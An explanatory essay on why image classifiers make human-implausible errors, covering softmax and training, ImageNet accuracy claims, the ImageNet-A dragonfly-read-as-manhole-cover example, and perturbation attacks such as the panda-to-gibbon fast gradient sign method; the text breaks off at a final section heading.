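# Why image classifiers succeed without human-like understanding: adversarial examples and the dragonfly read as a manhole cover

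## How an image classifier learns to assign labels

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "dragonfly", "bee" and "manhole cover". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using photographs that people have already labelled. A good classifier is right about ordinary photographs most of the time, but it also makes mistakes that no person would make. One widely used network labels a clear photograph of a dragonfly "manhole cover", and a change to the pixels too small for anyone to see can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

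Pictures that produce such errors are called adversarial examples, and researchers have argued for more than a decade about what they mean. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the errors suggest classifiers with excellent test results are "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. Whether that is right depends partly on what we mean by a concept, and partly on what a classifier computes and what its training rewards.

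### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a colour image as an array with a height, a width and three channels (red, green and blue), where each entry is a number from 0 to 255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore contains 150,528 numbers, none of which marks the boundary between the insect and the leaf.

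The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, using a separate set of weights for each label. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech show the arithmetic on a toy image of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, plus a constant of 1.1, and the total comes to −96.8. The weights for "dog" give 437.9, so the program ranks "dog" above "cat". If the picture shows a cat, the only way to correct the error is to change the weights.

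A deep network repeats the same operation in many layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and then applies a nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. Without this function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single layer of weighted sums. In a convolutional network, the type behind most of the classic results, the early layers slide small grids of weights across the picture, so that a pattern gets the same response wherever it lies. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, noted that the first-layer filters in one of their networks were mostly detectors of edges and textures. Later layers combine those responses into more complicated ones. The last layer has one output per label, but nobody decides what the layers before it should respond to.

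The final scores can be any numbers at all, so a formula called softmax converts them into percentages. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on up to zₙ, the share that goes to label k is

exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where exp(z) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Suppose a classifier with three labels gives these scores to a photograph:

| Label | Score | exp(score) | Share |
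|---|---|---|---|
| manhole cover | 6 | 403.4 | 97.6% |
| dragonfly | 2 | 7.4 | 1.8% |
| bee | 1 | 2.7 | 0.7% |

The classifier's confidence is the winning label's share, here 97.6%. Softmax calculates that share by comparing only the labels on offer, so 97.6% doesn't mean the picture is almost certainly a manhole cover. Adding 100 to all three scores, or subtracting 100, leaves the percentages unchanged, so they can't show whether the picture resembles any of the three in absolute terms. If "manhole cover" were removed from the list and the other two scores stayed the same, the classifier would label the same photograph a dragonfly with 73% confidence. If the photograph showed a teapot, the classifier would still have to divide 100% among a manhole cover, a dragonfly and a bee.

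### What training rewards

Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network did. The standard loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the share the network gave to the right label. For the photograph in the table, the loss is 4.02 if the right label is "dragonfly", which got 1.8%, and 0.02 if it is "manhole cover".

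The computer lowers the loss by gradient descent, and Wehrwein's *Softmax, Regularization, Gradient Descent* teaches the version that works on small batches of images. The computer works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. With softmax, this pushes each wrong label's score down in proportion to the share it received, and the right label's score up in proportion to the share it missed. For a dragonfly photograph with the scores above, the push is 0.98 upwards on "dragonfly", 0.98 downwards on "manhole cover" and a negligible 0.01 downwards on "bee". The computer traces these pushes back through the layers to every weight that contributed to the scores.

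During training, He and colleagues adjusted the network after every 128 photographs. They went through a training set of about 1.2 million photographs some 80 times, making roughly 750,000 adjustments. They also cropped, rescaled, mirrored and recoloured the photographs at random, so that the network would learn to give the same label under those changes. These random changes, the labels and the sliding filters were about all the knowledge of the visual world that anyone put in by hand.

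The loss depends only on the share of probability the classifier gives to the recorded label. Any pattern in the pixels that raises this share across the training photographs lowers the loss, and gradient descent favors one such pattern over another only if it helps more or is easier to reach. The pattern could be an insect's wings or the blurred green behind a typical close-up of an insect. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, point out that training ties the whole image to a label, including the background, and they found classifiers that link wood with nails and snow with shovels.

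Nothing in the training procedure refers to wings, insects, roads or the purpose of a manhole cover. Each label is just a position in a list, so training produces exactly the same network if "dragonfly" is renamed "label 17". The loss also does not depend on how absurd a mistake is. If a dragonfly photograph gets 1.8% for "dragonfly", the loss is 4.02 whether the rest of the probability went to "bee" or to "manhole cover".

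Classifiers may still use wings, which do predict the label and, across a million photographs, may well predict it better than green blur does. The loss doesn't determine which of these patterns the network learns, so researchers have to experiment on the trained network to find out.

### Accuracy, and the claim of 2015

Researchers usually measure a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images on which its top label matches the label on file. The network has not trained on these images, and in most work on adversarial examples they come from ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how its builders took 1,000 categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers to check them. Each photograph has one label,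 and the categories include "restaurant" and well over a hundred breeds of dog. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, judge about 12% of the labels on ImageNet's validation images to be wrong, but report that accuracy on this set is still the figure researchers in the field cite most often.

Accuracy on ImageNet has risen considerably. A table in *MAPS* (2026) gives 56.5% for AlexNet, the network whose 2012 victory started the deep learning boom, 76.1% for the widely used ResNet-50, and 84.1% for the newer ConvNeXt-Base. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a network trained on ImageNet alone. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for a network that was trained on far more data from other sources and needed only a new final layer for the ImageNet labels.

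Using test accuracy to predict accuracy on other photographs relies on an assumption that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) state explicitly in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. The assumption is that the test set is a random sample from an underlying distribution of labelled images, and that future images will come from the same distribution. Under this assumption, test accuracy is a good estimate of future accuracy. When the images in use differ in kind from the training images, which researchers call a distribution shift, the estimate no longer has a basis.

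Recht and colleagues tested how well classifiers tolerate small departures from this assumption. They built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images, using photographs from the same source and period and giving workers the same instructions, and ran existing classifiers on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%. Chance could account for about one point. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which suggests that researchers had not tuned their models to the old test images. When the team kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level. The size of the drop is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that puts it below 3.6 points, which would still be a loss caused by an unintended change in the images.

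The well-known claim that classifiers had overtaken people dates from February 2015. It was based on top-5 error, a more lenient measure that counts an answer as wrong only if the label on file is missing from the classifier's five best guesses. Kaiming He and colleagues reached 4.94% by combining six networks, and compared this with a human error of 5.1%. Russakovsky and colleagues had obtained the human figure from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second annotator, with less practice, got 12.0% wrong.

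Although the totals were similar, the errors were quite different. Of the first annotator's mistakes, 37% were confusions between closely related kinds, such as breeds of dog, and another 24% occurred because he didn't realise that a label was on the list. For GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, 21% of errors came from small or thin objects and 13% from photo filters, neither of which caused the annotator any mistakes. He and his colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still failed on everyday objects in cases that people find trivial.

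*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) later made a more thorough comparison. Five people trained on the full list of labels, and any label that correctly described something in the picture counted as right. All five beat the models of early 2015, by 3 to 9 points, and only the newest models matched the best person. On the 590 labels for inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99% and the best network 95%. On the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues, the people's scores fell by at most 1 point and the networks' by 5 to 8. All five people were co-authors of the paper, and three had seen the test images months earlier while checking labels, but the top scorer had not.

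### What having the concept would involve

Accuracy, then, tells us how often the labels come out right on one kind of photograph, and says little about the grounds for them. To have a concept, in a modest working sense, is to sort things into a kind on grounds that survive changes of setting and appearance, and to draw on related knowledge in doing so. For "dragonfly" this breaks down into abilities that an experimenter can test:

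- recognising the insect where dragonflies seldom appear in photographs, on a road or a gardening glove
- recognising it from an odd angle, half hidden, very small, through a photo filter, or as a sketch or a plush toy (all cases in which Russakovsky and colleagues found people sturdier than GoogLeNet)
- giving the same answer after a change to the pixels that nobody can see
- withholding the label from things that merely accompany dragonflies or share their colours, such as an empty pond with reeds
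- signalling that nothing on the list fits, when nothing does
- making near misses when wrong, so that "bee" is a likelier slip than "manhole cover"
- using what one knows about the kind: a dragonfly is an insect, it has wings and can fly off, whereas a manhole cover is a heavy lid over a shaft in the road

A plain classifier can't be tested on the last of these because it returns only scores; the test would need a model that answers in words. People don't always show every ability on the list either. Someone who can't tell a komondor from other large dogs still knows what a dog is, and a child who calls a dragonfly a bee presumably understands part of the concept. So it seems better to treat the abilities as separable and ask which of them each failure counts against.

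### Measuring a change to a picture

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a model gets it wrong, though people still see the right answer. To keep altered pictures recognizable to people, experimenters set a limit on the size of the alteration in advance. They call this limit the perturbation budget and write it as ε (epsilon). They commonly measure size in one of two ways. The max norm, or L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The straight-line distance, or L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

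The two measures can give very different results. If the 150,528 values in the earlier picture are scaled from 0 to 1, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store is 1/255. Changing every value by that step gives a largest change of about 0.004 and a straight-line distance of about 1.5. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 by both measures. The single-value change is therefore about 255 times bigger when measured by largest change, but smaller when measured by straight-line distance.

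Goodfellow and colleagues support the first measure by noting that an ordinary digital image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range of pixel values, so there is no sensible reason for a classifier to assign a different label when every change is below that precision. When larger changes are allowed, a separate check is needed that people still see the same thing, because neither measure matches human eyesight very well. For example, shifting a finely striped picture sideways by one pixel changes many of its values a great deal, but the picture looks the same.

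Both measures also require an original image to compare with. The dragonfly photograph has none because nobody altered it. Hendrycks and colleagues found it by searching for pictures that a classifier already got wrong.

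## A dragonfly read as a manhole cover

The dragonfly photograph comes from ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes that Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2019. The first figure in the 2021 conference version of their paper shows that a ResNet-50 labelled the dragonfly "manhole cover" and a fox squirrel "sea lion", both with 99% confidence.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call such pictures natural adversarial examples, meaning unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. According to MIT Technology Review's *A new set of images that fool AI*, critics of earlier research had argued that a hacker wouldn't bother to lay a specially computed noise pattern over a photograph when a completely different photograph might work. Hendrycks, then a PhD student at Berkeley, compiled his collection in response.

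Someone searched for the dragonfly photograph, so what we can learn from it about the network depends on how many photographs they examined and their criteria for keeping them.

### How 81,413 dragonflies became 80

Hendrycks and colleagues began their search by choosing 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that a mistake among them would be egregious. They point out that confusing Norwich and Norfolk terriers does less to show a classifier's faults than calling a Persian cat a candle. They left out classes that were rare, vague (such as "spiral"), often in the background (such as "valley"), or that tended to overlap. The final list includes "dragonfly" and "manhole cover" but not "damselfly", ImageNet's label for the dragonfly's slender relative.

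Next they downloaded photographs for each class, mostly from Flickr and iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify pictures of wildlife. iNaturalist supplied 81,413 photographs for the dragonfly class.

The researchers then filtered the photographs using two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. One had further training on the 200 classes, and for the other the researchers ignored the remaining 800 outputs. Each network labelled ten crops of every photograph, and the researchers deleted the photograph if any crop got the right label or if either network gave the right label more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 dragonfly photographs, or 11% of those downloaded.

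That means at least one of the networks gave the right label a substantial probability for roughly nine dragonflies in ten. It isn't an accuracy of 89%, since one lucky crop was enough to remove a picture. The 15% limit also excludes close errors. If a network gives a picture 50% for "manhole cover" and 40% for "dragonfly", it is wrong, but the picture doesn't qualify. In the photographs that stayed in, the networks gave the right label very little probability.

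The researchers wanted a wide variety of errors, but some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, turned up too often. They therefore drew up a shortlist on which no confusion appeared more than 15 times. The shortlist kept 1,452 dragonflies, which at no more than 15 pictures per wrong label must have had at least 97 different wrong labels. Because of the cap, a mistake the networks made a thousand times appears no more often on the shortlist than one they made 15 times, so we can't use ImageNet-A to estimate how often a ResNet-50 reads a dragonfly as a manhole cover.

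Graduate students made the final selection, spending several months picking out clear photographs of a single object. They memorised the classes so that they would notice when a picture also contained an object from another class. They kept 80 dragonfly photographs, about one in a thousand of those downloaded, and could have kept hundreds more with more time.

ResNet-50's low score on ImageNet-A was therefore to be expected. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists it as 0.00% for the standard network, below the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 labels.

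The strangeness of the errors is also partly a result of how the researchers chose the images and labels. They removed many of the labels that would make for a near miss, discarded the pictures on which the networks were uncertain, and thinned out the common confusions. If a network's top choice would be "damselfly", restricting it to the 200 labels forces a different answer. Making near misses when wrong is one of the abilities that go with having a concept. The manhole cover is weak evidence that the networks lack this ability, because the selection favoured far misses.

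### Other networks fail on the same photographs

The informative scores come from networks that were not used to filter the images. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a range of these, and the commonly used convolutional networks did almost as badly as the one used for filtering.

| Network | Labelled photographs used in training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 1.77% |
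| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 2.11% |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, trained afresh | ImageNet | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 6.05% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K (about 14 million), then ImageNet | 11.41% |
| Res2Net-50 | ImageNet | 14.59% |
| DeiT-base | ImageNet | 28.2% |

These figures are from 2021 or earlier. For comparison, a similar convolutional network, ResNeXt-50, scored 89.22% on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes.

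DenseNet-121's accuracy of only 2% on these photographs implies that the networks share most of the weaknesses that the filter found, although their designs differ. If they made their mistakes independently, DenseNet-121 would do about as well on these photographs as on any others. A picture that defeats one network is probably harder than average for all of them, so some drop is to be expected, but this one is very large. Researchers call this carryover of errors transfer, and it was not guaranteed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that when others filtered text questions in a similar way, the errors of the language model BERT did not reliably transfer to the weaker GPT-1.

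Human performance is evidence that the pictures aren't simply bad. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. That figure is rough, and a stranger would presumably do somewhat worse, because these students knew the class list by heart and graduate students had chosen the pictures for being clear. But no plausible correction brings it anywhere near the classifier's 2%.

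The other check is whether the labels are correct. A filter that keeps a classifier's failures will also collect mislabelled pictures, because a correct answer counts as wrong when the label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran the ImageNet-A rule on ImageNet's own validation images, for which careful relabellings exist, and found that 24.1% of the images that got through had a wrong label. The share appears to be lower in the released ImageNet-A. One annotator, who couldn't see the existing labels, put it at 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%. Guo gives 11.1% for ImageNet itself, so the months of hand selection seem to have removed many of the mislabelled pictures. Wrong labels can't explain scores of 2%, but they do suggest that a perfect classifier would score around 90% on ImageNet-A, and that some of the students' "errors" may have been correct.

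### Attempts at a repair

Hendrycks and colleagues varied the networks' training methods, training data and architectures to see which of these might explain any weakness the networks share.

Changing how networks learn achieved very little. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images perturbed to be as hard as possible, lowered the score to 1.68%. Training on photographs repainted in the textures of artworks raised the score by 0.13 points. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training photograph into another, did best of the methods tried, reaching 7.3%. Adversarial training can help in some forms, however. Li and colleagues list 38.09% for EfficientNet-B7, a much larger convolutional network, and 44.70% for a version trained on perturbed images in addition to the ordinary ones.

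Changing the training data helped a bit more, but only when the dataset was much larger. A ResNet-50 first trained to recognise scenes, using the Places365 collection, scored 1.56% after further training on ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this because other researchers had found that scene networks rely more on detectors for whole objects and less on detectors for textures. Training on ImageNet-21K, which has around ten times as many photographs as ImageNet, raised the score to 11.41%.

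They also took the ResNet-50 that scored 2.17%, trained it further on 80% of ImageNet-A, and tested it on the remaining 20%. It still got fewer than 2% right, and the right label was among its five best guesses less than 5% of the time. If the failures had one simple cause, such as too few training photos of insects on pavement, 6,000 examples might have been enough to correct it, so the result suggests that the photographs are hard for many different reasons. But 6,000 pictures is only about 30 per class, compared with more than a thousand per class in ImageNet, so training on many more such pictures might still work.

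*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes a related approach, an algorithm meant to remove training examples that a model can solve through spurious correlations. EfficientNet-B7 gained just 2% on ImageNet-A after training on the remaining examples. The paper acknowledges that such a filter may also remove examples that are genuinely easy, and a network presumably needs some of those to learn what a dragonfly looks like.

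The design of the network mattered more than any of this. Res2Net-50, which rearranges the inside of each ResNet block, classified 14.59% of the photographs correctly after training on ImageNet alone, more than the ordinary ResNet-50 did with ten times the data. DeiT-base, also trained only on ImageNet, reached 28.2%. It is a transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others, without any convolution. However, its training made heavy use of the tricks just mentioned, one of which raised a ResNet's accuracy by about 4 points.

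### Why the photographs are hard

As a group, the photographs differ a good deal from ImageNet's. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two collections by the statistics of a network's internal responses to them. The distance is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test images, and about 50 between its validation images and ImageNet-A. This is a large distribution shift, at least as measured by a network's responses, but we can't tell from the distance what has shifted.

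After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues offered several explanations for the errors. One is that networks overgeneralize. They classify metal as a sundial, thin radiating lines as a harvestman spider, and thick vertical and horizontal bars as a rocking chair. A candle was labelled "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, though the image had no pumpkin or carved face. A second explanation is that networks rely on background, associating dumpsters with garbage trucks and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. A third is that they rely on colour and texture. A ResNet-50 classified two other dragonflies, not the one in the manhole-cover picture, as a sea lion and a banana, the banana "presumably" because a yellow shovel lay nearby.

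These are impressions, formed by looking at a picture and its wrong label and thinking of a story that connects the two. People are good at that, and would probably find a story for many randomly chosen pairs. For colour there is at least a small experiment, on a single image. The researchers changed the colours of an image that the network had confidently labelled "banana", and the network then labelled it correctly. This is the right kind of evidence, because they altered one thing and the answer changed.

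Their series of a swimming alligator is harder to explain in any of these ways. The network labeled the animal a hummingbird in one frame and an obelisk in another, and it labeled other pictures of the swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". The animal and its surroundings can't have changed much from frame to frame. If the network simply associated the water with some wrong label, one would expect it to give that label more consistently.

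#### Taking the background away

Li and colleagues tested the background explanation. They first compared ImageNet-A with ImageNet in two classes, stingrays and red foxes. The ImageNet-A backgrounds were more cluttered, the animals often filled less of the frame, and some stingrays lay on a shore instead of swimming. The team then drew 100 photographs at random and used Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of an image that contributed most to a label's score. The network, a ResNeXt-50, classified 6 of the 100 correctly. In about 70% of its errors, the regions that contributed most to the wrong label did not overlap the object. It labelled one stingray "volcano" with 87.8% confidence, against 3% for "stingray", and one lynx "park bench" with 72.8% confidence.

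When the researchers ran Grad-CAM on the correct label instead, it often highlighted the animal. This suggests that the network did respond to the stingray to some extent, but responded more strongly to the surroundings.

If so, a network that relies only on the object should do better. Li and colleagues used an object detector, a program that draws boxes around likely objects and labels each box. They trained it on about 88,500 ImageNet photographs in which people had marked an object, and took its most confident label as the answer for the whole picture. A detector built on the network ResNeXt-101 scored 22.31%, compared with 5.85% for the plain network. Part of that gap came from larger input images, which alone raised the plain network's score to 7.43%.

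EfficientNet-B7 provides the cleanest comparison because the team lacked the computing power to retrain it, so its weights stayed the same. They had another detector propose 20 boxes per photograph and ran the network on each. Accuracy rose from 38.09% to 45.74%, and from 44.70% to 53.95% for the version trained with perturbed images. The same network was more accurate when it received only part of the photograph, which is good evidence that background causes some of the errors.

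The gain was about 9 points, and even the best combination got 46% of the photographs wrong. Boxes drawn by a program are imperfect, so Li and colleagues also cropped the objects by hand and released the result as a new test set, ImageNet-A-Plus. Existing classifiers still did much worse on it than skilled human annotators. Many of the remaining failures must come from something about the objects themselves, such as an odd pose or poor light.

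#### A larger claim for texture

In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) call natural adversarial examples "a consequence of texture bias", the tendency of networks to judge by surface pattern more than by shape. They got the idea from noticing that the ImageNet-A photographs a ResNet-50 labels "honeycomb" have strikingly similar textures, whatever they show.

The researchers fed the network 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 textures and recorded which object labels it assigned to each texture. It associated waffled patterns with waffle irons, for example. To decide which texture a photograph contains, they then compared the network's scores for that photograph with the label profile of each texture and took the closest match. Each class has a dominant texture, the one most common among its ordinary ImageNet pictures. More than 90% of ImageNet-A photographs contained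 a texture other than the dominant one for their true label. In up to 60%, the texture was the dominant one for the label that the network wrongly chose.

A weakness of this method is that it infers a picture's texture from the network's own output. If the network labels a picture "honeycomb", the picture's scores will resemble those for any texture the network also labels "honeycomb", whether or not a person would see that texture there. And ImageNet-A contains only pictures for which ResNet-50s gave the right label almost no confidence, so a match with the right label's texture was unlikely from the start. When Hoak and colleagues asked ten graduate students to choose among four textures for each picture, the students agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But those pictures came from ImageNet's ordinary validation set, where the network is usually right.

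So the 90% figure is much weaker evidence that texture is the cause than it first appears. Texture may well matter a great deal in these photographs, but showing this would require changing only the texture, as the banana experiment did with colour.

#### The manhole cover itself

Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain why the classifier labeled the dragonfly a manhole cover. The surface behind the insect may resemble cast metal or the road around a cover, or the network of veins in its wings may resemble the pattern on the lid. It's also possible that there is no real resemblance and "manhole cover" just happened to score highest. The 99% confidence doesn't rule this out, because confidence only measures how a label scored relative to the other available labels. With 200 labels, a raw score ten points above all the others is enough for 99%.

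The common explanation that the network responded to a texture remains a guess until someone reports a test of it on this photograph. The test would be easy to run. One could move the insect onto a background of reeds, or paint it out and leave the surface, and see which change affects the score.

### What a high score would mean

The scores so far come from networks from 2021 or earlier and don't describe what current models can do. Researchers still use the test set. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), for instance, uses it on models that match images with text, choosing among sentences such as "This is a photo of a dragonfly". These models typically learn from enormous numbers of captioned web pictures, so a scene unlike those in a ResNet-50's training data may resemble some in theirs.

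If such a model gets most of ImageNet-A right, it may have a better concept of a dragonfly, or it may only have seen dragonflies in more places. Li and colleagues raised a version of the second possibility in 2021, when the most promising way to improve scores was to use very large networks and huge amounts of extra data, such as 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. They warned that data gathered from the internet may have a similar origin to the ImageNet-A pictures. A model might even have trained on some of the test photographs.

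Hendrycks and colleagues filtered for pictures that ResNet-50s misclassified, so a network that makes different errors has an advantage on this test even if it is no better in general. If a new kind of model scored 60% and a DenseNet scored 2%, those scores would exaggerate how much better the new model is. A fair comparison would also need pictures selected because the new model misclassified them.

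Still, the choice between better concepts and more varied data is not clear-cut. If nearly every dragonfly in the training set sits in front of blurred green, the green is a useful cue. If the training set also has dragonflies on roads, gloves and shovels, the green becomes less useful and the wings become more useful by comparison. Varied data may therefore push a network towards cues that still work when the setting changes, and relying on such cues is a large part of what having the concept was supposed to involve. People also see things in many settings before they learn to recognise them.

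The 2021 results also suggest that data isn't the only thing that matters. Res2Net-50 and DeiT-base were trained on no more labelled photographs than AlexNet, but scored roughly 8 and 16 times as high. Training on ImageNet-21K, which has ten times as many pictures as ImageNet, helped less. This is perhaps because its makers collected it the same way as ImageNet, so it has many more kinds of object but not necessarily more unusual scenes.

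Repeating the search on the 81,413 dragonfly pictures, with the new model and the same filtering rules, would help decide the matter. If the remaining pictures are mostly distant specks and blurred wings that people also hesitate over, then the model's basis for labeling a picture "dragonfly" has come closer to ours. If they include plain, well-lit dragonflies in places where the training data had none, then the model has learned more settings and will probably fail again in the next unfamiliar one.

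## A panda read as a gibbon: changes too small to see

Hendrycks and colleagues had to search for photographs that their networks misclassified. Six years earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had shown in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* how to turn a picture that a network classifies correctly into a nearly identical one that it misclassifies. They report that this worked for every picture they tried, on every network they studied.

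### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues started with a picture x and chose a wrong label for it. They then looked for the smallest change r, measured by straight-line distance, that makes the network give x + r the wrong label while all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Finding the true minimum is too hard for a deep network, so they used a standard optimisation routine (L-BFGS) to minimise an easier quantity:

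c × (size of r) + loss(x + r, wrong label)

The size term keeps the change small, and the loss term falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the team varied it to find a small change that still produced the wrong label. The procedure resembles training, but it adjusts the picture instead of the network's weights.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes small changes to a random selection of pictures that made AlexNet classify them all as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065. If this was measured as in the paper's other experiments, by the root of the mean squared change on a scale from 0 to 1, it is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

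The networks withstood random noise much better than changes found by the search. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. The search found changes about a sixteenth as large that reduced accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change to its input. The limits range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and multiplying all eight gives a limit of about 790,000 for the whole network. The actual magnification may be far smaller, but this limit is too high to rule out adversarial examples, as a low one would have.

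### The same pictures mislead other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the search depended on accidents of a particular network, such as its random starting weights or the photographs it was trained on. They split MNIST's 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained small networks on each. They then altered test digits until one network got all of them wrong, and showed the altered digits to networks trained on the other half.

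Those networks got 5% to 8% of the altered digits wrong, compared with about 2% of unaltered digits. When the team increased the standard deviation of the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates rose to between 22% and 50%. Random noise of that strength caused errors on less than 3% of digits.

The weak effect at the original size is expected, because a search for the smallest change stops as soon as the answer flips, and a network whose boundary lies slightly further out will still get the digit right. The enlarged changes show that a direction that causes errors in one network often causes them in another trained on none of the same examples. This was the first evidence of transfer, though it came from small networks without convolution. For AlexNet, the paper reports only preliminary signs of the same behaviour.

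Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples never appear in a test set because they are extremely improbable. They also suggested that almost every ordinary picture has an adversarial example close to it, much as every real number has a rational number close to it.

### One step along the gradient

Szegedy's search needs many rounds of calculation for each picture. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

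x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Here ∇ₓ loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. It contains one number for every pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. The method then moves each pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss, which is the largest change the budget allows under the max norm.

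The computer gets these numbers by the same backward calculation it uses in training. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the same property makes it easy to improve a network's answers by adjusting its weights and to spoil them by adjusting the picture.

The best-known demonstration used a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The method only pushes a picture away from its correct label, so nobody had chosen "gibbon" as the target. The pattern of changes was not a faint picture of a gibbon that the network could detect, since Goodfellow and colleagues report that the network classified the pattern alone as "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence.

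The value 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary image file, after GoogLeNet rescales them. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow explains that the team made the change in the more precise numbers fed into the network, and that it was too small to alter the 8-bit image they published. By his account, the two panda pictures in the paper are identical.

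The method also worked on whole test sets. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums) got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A classifier with a single layer of weighted sums got 99.9% wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. These changes are visible, because 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

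### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like plain weighted sums, whereas researchers at the time tended to blame the networks' extreme nonlinearity. The single-layer classifier's failure supports Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, since its scores are just weighted sums.

Suppose such a classifier computes the score for "panda" from an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that an attacker may move each value by 1/255. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.00004, but all of them push in the same direction, so the total is

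150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the attacker chooses the directions at random, roughly half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, and they nearly cancel. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

Softmax turns these shifts into very different outcomes. The table starts from the classifier's 57.7% confidence in "panda" and assumes the other labels' scores stay the same.

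| Direction of the 1/255 changes | Typical shift in the panda's score | Panda's new confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Worst for the panda | 5.9 down | 0.4% |
| Random | 0.015 up or down | 58.1% or 57.3% |

A fall of 5.9 divides the panda's exponential by about 366, so another label will almost certainly overtake it. The shift of 0.015 from random changes alters the exponential by 1.5%, which matters only if two labels were nearly tied. To match the effect of the worst-case changes, random ones would have to be 388 times as large, or about one and a half times the entire range from black to white.

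A shift of 5.9 is also realistic for the actual panda image. "Gibbon" had at most 42.3% at the start, and "panda" had at most 0.7% at the end, so the gap between their scores moved by at least 5.3. It probably moved by more, because "gibbon" shared that 42.3% with 998 other labels.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the shift as ε·m·n, where ε is the limit on the change to each value, m is the average size of the weights, and n is the number of values in the picture. The limit stays the same however large the picture is, but the shift grows in proportion to n. They remark that people have poor intuitions about this because we live in three dimensions, which are too few for small effects to add up in this way.

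### Evidence for the linear account, and its limits

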